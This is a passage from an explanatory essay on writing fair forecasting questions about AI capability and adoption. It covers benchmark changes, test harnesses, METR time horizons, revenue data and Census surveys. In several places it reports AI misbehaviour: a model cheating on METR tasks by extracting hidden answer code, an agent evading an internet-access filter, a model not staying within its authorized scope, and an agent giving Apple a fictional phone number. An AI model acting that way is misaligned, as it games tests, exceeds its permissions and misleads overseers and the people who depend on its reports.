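| Version of the test | At least 100 real projects, each of which an experienced developer expects to take 40 to 160 hours without AI. The researchers fix the list before they assign projects to groups. |
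| Who runs it | A research group that both opponents approve by 31 December 2026. |
| Tools and budget | With AI: any tool on public sale on 1 June 2027, up to $2,000 per project, for developers with six months' practice. Without AI: no generative AI, including code completion. |
| Source | The research group's own published report. |
| Cut-off | The trial ends on 31 October 2027, and the report appears by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027. |
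| If the source fails | The organizer annuls the question if the report is late or covers fewer than 80 projects. |

Annulling the question is the right fallback here because a missing trial is not evidence for Lunt. If the question resolved to "no" by default, he would win whenever the researchers ran out of money.

The new question is narrower than the claim. Lunt might object that AI fails on large projects, which the trial leaves out. His opponent might object that the biggest gains come when a company reorganizes its work around AI, which a trial of separate projects also misses. Both objections are reasonable, and both sides should raise them before the closing date. A trial like this is expensive, so it is only worth running if the two sides give clearly different probabilities for a "yes".

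### Tests that changed or proved faulty

Most capability questions use an existing benchmark and need no special trial. But benchmarks can change, as AI Digest's question about the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 shows. According to Epoch AI, an update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and the maintainers later altered 10% of the task instructions. In addition, 10% of the tasks rely on live web data, so they can become easier or harder even if nobody edits them. Respondents who extrapolated from the starting score of 24.5% were predicting results on a test whose tasks had mostly changed by the time the question resolved.

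Epoch AI also corrected the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%. That correction would have switched the answer to a yes-or-no question with a 70% threshold from "no" to "yes". The organizers could have prevented both problems by asking for the score on the tasks as they stood on the closing date, and by setting a day after which the resolution was final. A frozen version only helps if someone still runs it, so the organizers would also have needed to pay for a run themselves or accept that the question might be annulled.

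Maintainers sometimes change a test to correct errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. A model that solves the same 20 problems in both versions would score 40% on the old one and 47% on the new one, without any gain in ability. A forecasting question could include a clause that accepts corrected scores only if the maintainers also rescore the model that supplied the starting figure. Forecasters could then see how much of a rise came from the correction.

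The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified contained faulty problems despite its name. In its review of the 2025 forecasts, Epoch AI cited analyses that put the error rate between 5% and 10%, and doubted that errors explained why the best score had stopped near 81%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%), had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores.

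Whether any model would reach 90% therefore depended partly on errors in the test itself. The question's writer could have added a clause saying that if an audit finds faults in more than 5% of the problems, only the sound problems count. The clause would have to name the auditor, because OpenAI's models take this test and the company has an interest in the outcome.

### Scores that depend on who runs the test, and how

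The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory during a test. It had an unusually large effect on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires an AI system to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. In September 2026 the benchmark's makers tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

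The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less to produce, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

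OpenAI had described the effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Even so, reports soon mixed up the two kinds of score. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage was among the reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

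Suppose a question had asked whether any AI system would score 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. Astra's results would support either answer, depending on the harness, so the writer needed to name the Standard harness and rule out any harness that the organizers introduced after the closing date. The question also needs a rule for the reasoning setting. "The best score at any setting" is safer than "the highest setting" because more reasoning did not always raise Astra's score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 35.2% with none, and its best Provider Adapter score came at the third-highest setting. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses with clear labels, which will make such questions easier to write.

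The same model can score differently on the same benchmark when a different evaluator runs the test. Respondents to the 2025 survey saw o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath as a starting point, but that figure came from OpenAI's internal tests. Epoch AI ran the tests that settled the question, and its own best result for o3 was about 18.7%. The final score was 40.7%, so the rise over the year was about 17 percentage points from OpenAI's figure but 22 from Epoch's. A question can prevent this discrepancy by requiring the starting and final figures to come from the same evaluator.

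The RE-Bench question in the same survey was settled from incomplete results because no evaluator had tested everything. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The organizers settled the question at 1.13, from a run of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have done better, but the organizers had no results for them. The missing problems matter because the highest possible score varies from 1.25 to 2.53 between problems. The average maximum is 1.82 over all seven, but for a set of five it could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are left out. A question writer can require results on the full set and, if there are none by the cut-off, have the organizer commission a run. Printing the maximum next to the question would also help, since some respondents forecast scores above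 1.82.

### Measures that run out and categories that disappear

METR's time horizon is supposed to keep rising after ordinary benchmarks saturate, but it also has an upper limit. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR excluded the cheating attempts, and to over 270 hours when METR counted them as successes.

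The 95% interval was 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the 71-hour estimate. The second interval was wider partly because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

A question on whether the time horizon would pass 24 hours could therefore resolve "no" under METR's usual rule, "yes" under either alternative, or not at all if the resolver needs a figure METR considers reliable. The writer should specify METR's usual rule and decide in advance whether an estimate counts if METR calls it unreliable. It is better still to keep thresholds within the range the tasks can measure and group everything above it into one answer, such as "above the reliable range". The detail this loses would have been mostly noise. The writer might also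 ask for a second evaluator, because OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post, although METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

The annulled survey question about OpenAI's persuasion rating had a simpler fault. Its answer depended on a category that OpenAI could drop. Respondents had put a median probability of 40% on a rise from medium to high. The question's writer could have named a panel to apply OpenAI's 2023 definition to its models if the company stopped doing so. Even then, the original question would have combined what the models could do with what OpenAI chose to declare, so someone could judge the models correctly and still get the answer wrong by misjudging the company. Epoch AI thinks that some respondents overrated OpenAI's incentive to understate risks.

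### Tasks that need a human judge

A panel that applies an old definition has to use judgment, and so does anyone who tests AI on work without a single correct result. Kapoor and colleagues call such tests open-world evaluations. An AI agent, a model that can take many steps on its own with tools such as a web browser, attempts a long task in realistic conditions. The researchers run one task or a few, step in when something irrelevant to the test blocks the agent, and read the records of what it did rather than reduce the result to an average score.

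Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can overstate ability, because developers can train models for any task described precisely enough to grade automatically. Scores can also understate ability if an agent fails only because a CAPTCHA blocks it.

Their project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), runs these evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000. Only $25 was spent on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

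A question on whether an AI agent will publish an app without human help needs to define "help". In one experiment, people stepped in five times, four because of Apple's rules or infrastructure trouble and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The researchers said they had to make a judgment call about one of the first four, a software crash. The answer could be "yes" with one exception if only the agent's own failure counts, or "no" if all five interventions do. The question writer would need to list the permitted kinds of help in advance and decide whether one avoidable lapse is acceptable.

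A capability question also needs a rule for judging quality. Apple's acceptance of an app is easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee good work. Apple approved this app even though its sound switch does nothing and the agent gave Apple a fictional phone number.

The project's study of AI research is closer to the dispute between the two outlooks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about controlling the "personas" of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data has become less accurate in use. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the papers' original authors graded the results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

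Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for the model and computing power for experiments. The authors scored the resulting papers as conference reviewers would, from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"). The personas paper got a 2 and the other got a 1. The agents handled the engineering well. They rented and repaired computing equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But they settled on an approach too early and didn't start again when it failed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems.

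Twelve collaborators made predictions before seeing any results. Their median probability that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" was 30%. They gave a 60% chance that the agents would produce some minor finding of interest to the authors, and they did. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug.

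The collaborators could check these predictions because they concerned grades and recorded events. But the collaborators still disagree about why the papers were bad. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents stuck with their early ideas. There would be no agreed way to settle a prediction that agents would "lack creativity."

The study has obvious weaknesses as a source for resolving questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the same questions. One member of the research team, Stephan Rabanser, also co-wrote one of the original papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence. The team published the reviews and records so that others can check their interpretation, but withheld the detailed material for the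 paper that wasn't yet public.

Two papers are also a very small sample. If agents could earn acceptance on 30% of such questions, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time, while ten would all fail only 3% of the time. A writer who wants to use a shadow evaluation for 2027 should therefore ask for at least ten papers. The writer should also fix the passing grade, the agents' budget and the choice of graders before anyone selects the papers.

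### Asking a panel for its later opinion

When a prediction is too broad for any single experiment to settle, an organizer can ask forecasters to predict what a panel will think when the time comes. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts along with superforecasters and members of the public. It described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each scenario was the closest to reality.

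The first LEAP report presented the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out two mistakes. A scenario can be the closest of three without coming true, so 23% could not be the probability that the rapid scenario would happen. It also wasn't clearly a probability at all, because the question asked for a share of votes. In November 2025 the institute corrected the wording to say the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

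Two panelists could both answer 23% and mean different things. One might be sure that the world of 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid". The other might see a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone votes for "rapid", and expect no votes for it otherwise, which gives an average share of 23%. If "rapid" needs a majority to win, the first panelist gives it no chance and the second gives it 23%. The organizers could have avoided the confusion by asking for the probability that more than half of the voters would choose "rapid".

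A panel question should also specify who may vote, how many must vote, and the exact text they will see. LEAP's panelists were predicting the votes of their own panel. Someone who had forecast slow progress might, without any dishonesty, be slower to recognize rapid progress. A jury that made no forecasts would avoid this.

### When a judged question is worth the trouble

Judged questions take more time. The expert who checked the questions for Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes for each, while a shadow evaluation takes days of a specialist's time. Judges also make mistakes. But we may learn little about the dispute from a question that is easy to settle. ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI despite its near-perfect result, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the world.

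Forecasters can estimate how much accuracy is worth giving up for relevance. In the earlier example, the probabilities for a judged question were 80% under one outlook and 40% under the other, which gives an expected 0.335 nats of evidence if the first outlook is right and the judges are never wrong. If the judges are wrong one time in ten, whichever answer is true, the probability of a recorded "yes" becomes 74% under the first outlook and 42% under the second, and the expected evidence falls to 0.21 nats. If they are wrong three times in ten, it falls to 0.05. A benchmark question that always resolves correctly, but for which the probabilities are 60% and 50%, provides only 0.02. Even fairly unreliable judges can therefore be worth using on a question where the outlooks differ widely.

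The calculation holds only if errors in both directions are equally likely. If judges who favor the gradual outlook reject 30% of genuine successes, an event with a true probability of 80% gets a "yes" only 56% of the time. Asking the same judges more questions won't help, because their errors all go in the same direction. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people with different views run these evaluations, and they invite critics to collaborate on the next ones. In a forecasting contest, each side could name half of the judges before the closing date, and the judges could grade the work without knowing who made which forecast.

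An organizer can also ask two questions about the same work, one precise and one that requires judgment. For the next shadow evaluation, the precise question might be whether the agents submit complete papers, with code that reproduces every result, and without human help on the engineering. The other would be whether the original authors would accept the papers. In the July 2026 study, the agents nearly met the first standard but clearly failed the second. A forecaster who had asked only about engineering would have missed the part of research where the agents failed.

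## Writing questions about adoption, revenue and release

Even an AI agent that could write conference-quality papers would change little outside the laboratory until a company released it and people used it. Questions about release and use have fewer technical pitfalls than benchmark questions, but the data for answering them are worse. A private company doesn't have to publish its revenue, a survey covers only the firms that reply, and outsiders may first hear of a new model months after its developers started using it.

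### The chain from release to profit

Deployment can be measured at successive stages. A company releases a model, people get access to it, and some use it regularly. Firms adopt it, their workers do tasks with it, and those tasks produce output, which may eventually raise profit or productivity. One measure can rise quickly while the next barely moves, so a forecaster who expects AI adoption to "surge" has to say which measure they mean.

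Developers announce their own releases and who can use them. Stanford HAI's AI Index covers regular use by individuals. The most frequently updated source on firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes as biweekly and nationally representative. The Federal Reserve (2026) discusses it alongside the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers individuals, in a note on AI adoption. Researchers estimated that generative AI assisted 1.3% to 5.4% of US work hours in late 2024, based on how often and how long those individuals used it at work. The consulting firm McKinsey asks companies about AI and profit, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes labor productivity, the value of output per hour worked.

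| Link | Regular source | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model released | Developers' launch announcements | None | "Release" can mean ten testers or everyone |
| People with access | Developers' lists of eligible plans and countries, updated with launches | Days | Nobody independent counts the people |
| Regular users | Stanford HAI, yearly | Up to a year | Daily and occasional users may count alike |
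| Firms using it | Census Bureau, every two weeks | Weeks | One user in a firm counts as much as a thousand |
| Tasks done | Real-Time Population Survey, at least yearly so far | Months | Workers have to remember how long they used AI |
| Output produced | Public records of software releases and downloads, continuous | Days | They cover one trade, and quantity rather than quality |
| Profit or productivity | McKinsey, yearly; Bureau of Labor Statistics, quarterly | Weeks to months | Firms guess at AI's share of profit, and much besides AI affects productivity |

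Revenue belongs in the middle of the chain because customers pay for access and continued use, and also for tasks when the price depends on volume.

The two outlooks probably differ least about how many people and firms will use AI. Both allow for popular AI products, and slow adoption would not count against AI 2027, whose feedback loop runs inside one company, OpenBrain. Questions about release, output and profit look more promising. OpenBrain keeps its best model for its own research, so people with the fast outlook should give a higher probability to a long gap between internal use and release. AI as Normal Technology implies that output and profit will trail use by years, because firms have to reorganize first.

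A year may be too short for either side to predict much change in national productivity. Output in a single industry that adopted AI early, such as software, is a better subject for a question. These are inferences from the two texts, so an organizer should still ask each side for its own numbers.

### Annualized revenue and stale baselines

The faster a company grows, the more its annualized revenue exceeds its revenue for the year. If monthly revenue triples over a year at a steady rate and reaches $1 billion in December, annualized revenue is $12 billion, about 1.6 times the $7.6 billion the company earned that year. If monthly revenue rises 4.8-fold instead, the ratio is almost 1.9.

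The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose about 4.8-fold in 2025, to an annualized $30.4 billion. If it grew at a steady rate, the companies earned about $16.4 billion over the calendar year. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was $16 billion, which would have been almost exactly right if the question had asked for revenue earned over the year instead of annualized revenue.

The evidence that respondents misread the question is weak. Of the 33 written explanations Epoch AI examined, nine explicitly referred to annualized revenue, two were clearly about the full year and 22 were too vague to classify. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third in the survey, did confuse the two quantities, and her forecast of $17 billion was very close to the companies' total revenue for 2025. She then realized that the confusion had probably not affected her number, because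 she had multiplied the annualized baseline on the survey page by the growth she expected.

The $4.7 billion baseline was out of date because OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualized revenue was around $5.5 billion and Anthropic's around $0.9 billion, a total of $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling gives $14.1 billion from the old baseline and $19.2 billion from the later one. Cotra remembered starting from about $4.5 billion, and applying her own growth multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion.

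Forecasters can correct for this themselves by extrapolating each component from its own date. Someone who expected revenue to triple every year should have multiplied OpenAI's August 2024 figure by 4.3, since it was 16 months old by December 2025. They should have multiplied Anthropic's figure by 3, since it was a projection for the end of 2024, and xAI's November figure by 3.3. The total is $18.9 billion, which recovers nearly all of the difference but is still far below the outcome, so the stale baseline explains only part of the error.

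A question writer can print the month beside each component. Asking for a ratio, such as revenue in December 2027 divided by revenue in December 2026, may be even better, with the resolver taking both figures from the same source once they are available. Forecasters then need no baseline, but an error in either figure changes the answer.

### Unaudited and leaked figures

Even the current figure can be uncertain, as reports on OpenAI in 2026 show. On 13 August, *The Business Times* reported that the company's revenue run rate, another name for annualized revenue, had passed $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the Axios report.

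The two figures imply growth of up to 75% in less than seven weeks. Revenue may have grown that fast, but "over $40 billion" could have been an old figure when it appeared, and recurring revenue is not quite the same as a month's revenue times twelve. Recurring revenue leaves out one-time sales, and some companies include signed contracts that customers haven't started paying for. A forecaster shouldn't calculate a growth rate from two leaks unless both give the month and the definition.

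Now suppose a question had asked whether OpenAI's annualized revenue would exceed $60 billion by the end of September 2026. A resolver who accepted the Axios report would answer "yes", one who required confirmation from the company would have no figure, and one who relied on the August report might answer "no". For December 2027, the writer could settle the matter in advance with a clause like this:

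> Annualized revenue means the company's revenue for December 2027 times twelve. The resolver uses the best source available on 31 March 2028, in this order: accounts filed with a regulator; a public statement by the company or a named executive; the median figure from at least two news organizations that each have their own sources. A report that repeats another organization's figure does not count. If a source gives only fourth-quarter revenue, the resolver multiplies it by four. If the news reports fall on both sides of the threshold, the organizer annuls the question. Later figures do not change the answer.

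The quarterly rule lowers the result slightly. If a company's revenue triples in a year, its fourth-quarter revenue times four is 8% or 9% below its December revenue times twelve. Forecasters can allow for this if they know the rule before the closing date.

Annulling a question is reasonable when the reports fall on both sides of the threshold, since the true figure is then probably close to it and either answer would have told us little. Annulling is riskier when no figure is reported. A company that wants investors is more likely to confirm a good month than a bad one, so annulling whenever it stays silent may remove mostly disappointing results. For that case, the clause could add a panel to estimate revenue from the available evidence.

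### The Census Bureau's broader question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to the Economic Innovation Group, the share answering "yes" rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The wording left out uses such as writing advertisements or sorting tax records. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents didn't see their business as a producer of goods or services, so they thought the question did not apply to them. Others first answered "no" and then, in interviews, described ways they were using AI.

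The Bureau therefore changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". The measured share immediately rose from about 10% to 17% or 18%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to firms that reported uses in marketing, administration and finance, rather than to a surge in actual use. Under the new wording, the share grew from 18% to 22% in the eight months to July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

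Suppose an organizer had asked in September 2025 whether the survey would show at least 15% of firms using AI by the following July. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits a trend of 4.4 percentage points a year to the old series from August 2024 on, though that starting point is exploratory because it was selected using the data. Extended to July 2026, the trend reaches a little under 14%, so "no" would have been a sensible forecast. But the first report on the new wording would have settled the question as "yes", and forecasters who expected rapid adoption would have gained credit because the questionnaire changed. Comparing 10% with 22% across the change in wording makes use appear to more than double in ten months, but it grew by about a fifth in eight months when the wording stayed the same.

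Converting the new figures into the old ones isn't straightforward either. A share of 22% on the broader question corresponds to about 12% on the old one if the broader question always gives 1.8 times the old share, but to 14% if it always adds 8 points. The choice also affects whether adoption seems to have sped up, because annual growth rose from 4.4 percentage points to about 6 but fell from about 80% to 35% in proportional terms. A fair conversion would need a period in which the Bureau asked both questions. Without one, a question writer can quote the survey item in full and state that, if the Bureau changes the wording, the organizer will use the last figure from the old wording, or annul the forecasting question if that figure is more than three months old.

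The writer also has to choose what to count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a supplement to the same survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. Most firms are small, so growth among large employers hardly affects the percentage of firms using AI. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* notes that use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In early May the national figure was 19.8%, with 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail. Two forecasters could give different figures for "business adoption" and both be right if one meant large technology firms and the other meant shops.

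Nonresponse is another weakness. A presentation on the National Academies website gives a response rate of around 10% for an earlier supplement, with about 117,000 businesses replying. With that many replies, chance error is small, but bias may not be. If firms that use AI were a quarter more likely to reply, a true share of 18% would appear as 21.5%, a difference nearly as large as the growth from November to July. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* describes a weighting adjustment for nonresponse, but also says the Bureau does not edit the answers. If the bias stays constant, changes in the share over time are more trustworthy than the share itself.

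The survey also records whether firms expect to use AI within six months, which gives forecasters a good starting point. The Federal Reserve found that around 9% of firms planned to at the beginning of 2025, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. In the supplement around the turn of 2026, firms' answers implied 22% within six months, which is roughly what happened. People with either outlook can copy the firms' expected rate, so a six-month question on this survey is easy to forecast well but unlikely to show which outlook is more accurate.

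### When activity grows faster than results

Questions about output are harder to write, but recent findings suggest they are worth the effort. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity in software development by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If coding activity rose by the full 180%, developers did about 2.2 times as much of it per release as before.

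Someone with the gradual outlook can point out that developers still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to install it, and that users have no more attention to give when code becomes easier to produce. Someone with the fast outlook can reply that releases may have become bigger or better, and that public releases leave out software that companies write for their own use, including the code for AI research. A count of releases can't settle this disagreement. A follow-up question could cover how much releases will have risen a year from now, measured by the same method, and a second could cover downloads. If releases catch up with activity within a year, the obstacles were probably easier to overcome than the gradual outlook implies.

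McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* shows a similar gap among companies. The share of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue that were scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of companies reporting any effect on EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) stayed at 37%.

The flat 37% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that reported a tiny effect in 2025 and a large one in 2026 counts as a "yes" both times. Total profit from AI could have grown a good deal without changing the percentage. Companies that began scaling agents in the past year may also have paid for them before seeing any return. A better forecasting question would ask what share of firms that were already scaling agents a year earlier attribute at least 5% of their EBIT to AI. Both numbers also come from what companies told a consulting firm that sells advice on AI.

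### Asking economists, AI experts and forecasters

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most questions concerned 2030 and 2050, but five were short-term: US unemployment and inflation in March 2026, growth in real GDP and in labor productivity between the fourth quarters of 2025 and 2026, and the highest annual recurring revenue of any AI-focused company at the end of December 2026. Respondents gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for each.

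The revenue question defines "AI-focused" as earning more than half of revenue from AI models, tools or services, and it excludes one-time sales. Its baseline has the same fault as the one in AI Digest's survey. The graph showed $10 billion for OpenAI in June 2025, because the company had not confirmed a July report of $12 billion. But the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and OpenAI's finance chief put the figure for 2025 above $20 billion. A respondent who expected revenue to triple yearly but forgot that June 2025 was 18 months before the target date would have answered $30 billion instead of $52 billion. Respondents in February also had four more months of news than those in October, so comparing their forecasts fairly requires knowing the date of each.

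If the company publishes no figure, the resolver takes the median estimate from at least three reputable business news outlets by April 2027. The rule doesn't require the outlets to have separate sources, so three articles about one leak could settle the question.

The groups' near-term economic forecasts hardly differed, with each group's median for yearly GDP growth up to 2030 at 2.4% or 2.5%. The groups were also fairly close on AI progress. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for 2030. The "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, got an average of 12.6% from superforecasters, 14.0% from economists, 16.1% from AI experts and 18.1% from the public. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario a higher probability, 45.0%, than the other groups did.

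The groups' forecasts differed more when respondents had to assume rapid progress. The scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and the instructions included a reminder that regulation or social norms might delay use. Under that assumption, the median forecast for the share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030 was 25% among AI experts, 24% among economists and 15% among superforecasters. Without it, the medians were 12%, 10% and 10%, respectively. Under rapid progress, AI experts expected GDP to grow 5.3% a year in the years before 2050, and economists expected 3.5%.

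Karger and colleagues also split the experts' long-run disagreement into differences in the probabilities they gave the scenarios and differences in what they expected within a scenario. They concluded that most of the disagreement was about the economic effects of very capable AI rather than how soon it would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper, lists reasons economists gave for expecting small effects. Some expected human labor to remain a bottleneck in many sectors, some recalled how long electrification took to produce economic gains, and others cited the time it takes to build power plants and data centers. These reasons are close to the arguments for the gradual outlook, and they support writing adoption questions that assume AI reaches a stated capability.

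Forecasts varied more within each group than between groups. Among AI experts, the middle half of forecasts for work hours under rapid progress ran from 15% to 40%. An organizer who wants two opposed outlooks would therefore do better to ask people what they expect and group them by their answers than to recruit an economist and an AI engineer and assume they disagree. The sample calls for some caution, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (about 3%) completed the survey.

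### Models that a company withholds or restricts

A deployment forecast can fail because a company decides not to release a capable model. On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI authorized.

A forecaster who had predicted "OpenAI will have a model better than GPT-6 Astra by the end of October" might claim success, and an opponent might answer that nobody could use it. The writer can avoid the dispute by asking three questions:

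- **Capability.** By the closing date, will the developer or an outside evaluator publish a score above the threshold for any model, whether or not customers can use it?
- **Internal use.** Will the developer state that its staff used such a model for ordinary research or engineering work, outside tests of the model itself, on at least 20 days of the final quarter?
- **Public release.** Will any adult in the United States be able to use the model through a standard paid plan, without applying for approval?

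The last definition matters because many releases are partial. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September, and the version it planned for the general public refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Anyone writing a question about public release should therefore specify whether a model with some abilities blocked counts. Such a model probably should count in a forecast about office work, but it shouldn't in one about cyberattacks.

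Pauses in training or use can also affect the three answers differently. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent had evaded a filter on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. A two-week pause in training might delay a capability past a question's closing date. A ban on running models with tools immediately stops most internal use but doesn't change the models' capabilities.

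Questions about internal use and public release should stand even if a pause affects them, because whether companies hold their models back is part of the forecast. Some forecasters will want the organizer to annul any affected question. For capability questions, the writer can accept any score from before the pause.

Keeping the questions separate also helps forecasters avoid mistaking a missing release for proof of slow progress. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will have a certain capability by December, and a 50% chance that, if it does, it will release the model by then. The chance of a release is 40%. If December passes without one, there is still a two-thirds chance that the company has the capability, because in 40 of the remaining 60 percentage points the model exists but hasn't been released.

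A shelved model is consistent with either outlook. The developer may keep using it for research, as OpenBrain does, or its unreliable behavior may be the kind of obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to keep capable systems out of use. What the developer does next should distinguish the two outlooks better than the decision to shelve the model, so a writer could add a conditional question: if a company withholds its most capable model for at least three months, will its researchers use it in their daily work during that time?

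## Turning an outlook into probabilities and ranges

Someone who expects AI to progress quickly still has to decide whether the best time horizon a year from now will be 20 hours or 90. If the quantity has a measured past, a forecaster can reach a number in five steps:

1. Find the latest figure and the date it belongs to.
2. List how fast the quantity grew over several past periods.
3. Choose among those rates, or weight them, and write down the reasons.
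4. Widen the estimate for measurement error and for surprises.
5. Check that the answer is possible on the scale in use.

### A year's growth in the time horizon

Suppose that at the end of January 2026, two forecasters want to predict the highest 50% time horizon that METR will report for any model released by late November. METR (2026) had just measured 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

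That figure should be dated to November 2025, when Anthropic released the model, even though METR published the table in January. A forecaster who starts counting in late January leaves out two months of growth. At a doubling time of 131 days, this mistake lowers the projection for November from 37 hours to about 26.

METR also gave doubling times for three periods. With a doubling time of d days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year.

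| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

The projections differ almost fivefold, so forecasters need to justify the rate they choose. The longest trend covers the most models, but some are as old as GPT-2. The shortest trend describes current methods best but is sensitive to the choice of tasks. On METR's previous task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would reduce the 92-hour projection to 54 hours.

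Forecasters can't tell from the curve alone when growth will slow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth, so small differences in the data can imply very different ceilings. A forecaster who expects a slowdown needs a reason from outside the data.

### From growth rates to a median and an interval

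The first forecaster, who has the fast outlook, thinks reasoning models changed the trend in 2024 and that AI's help with research will sustain the change. She puts 60% of her weight on 89 days, 30% on 131 and 10% on 196. The second, who has the gradual outlook, thinks reasoning models gave a one-time boost. He puts 10% on 89 days, 40% on 131 and 50% on 196.

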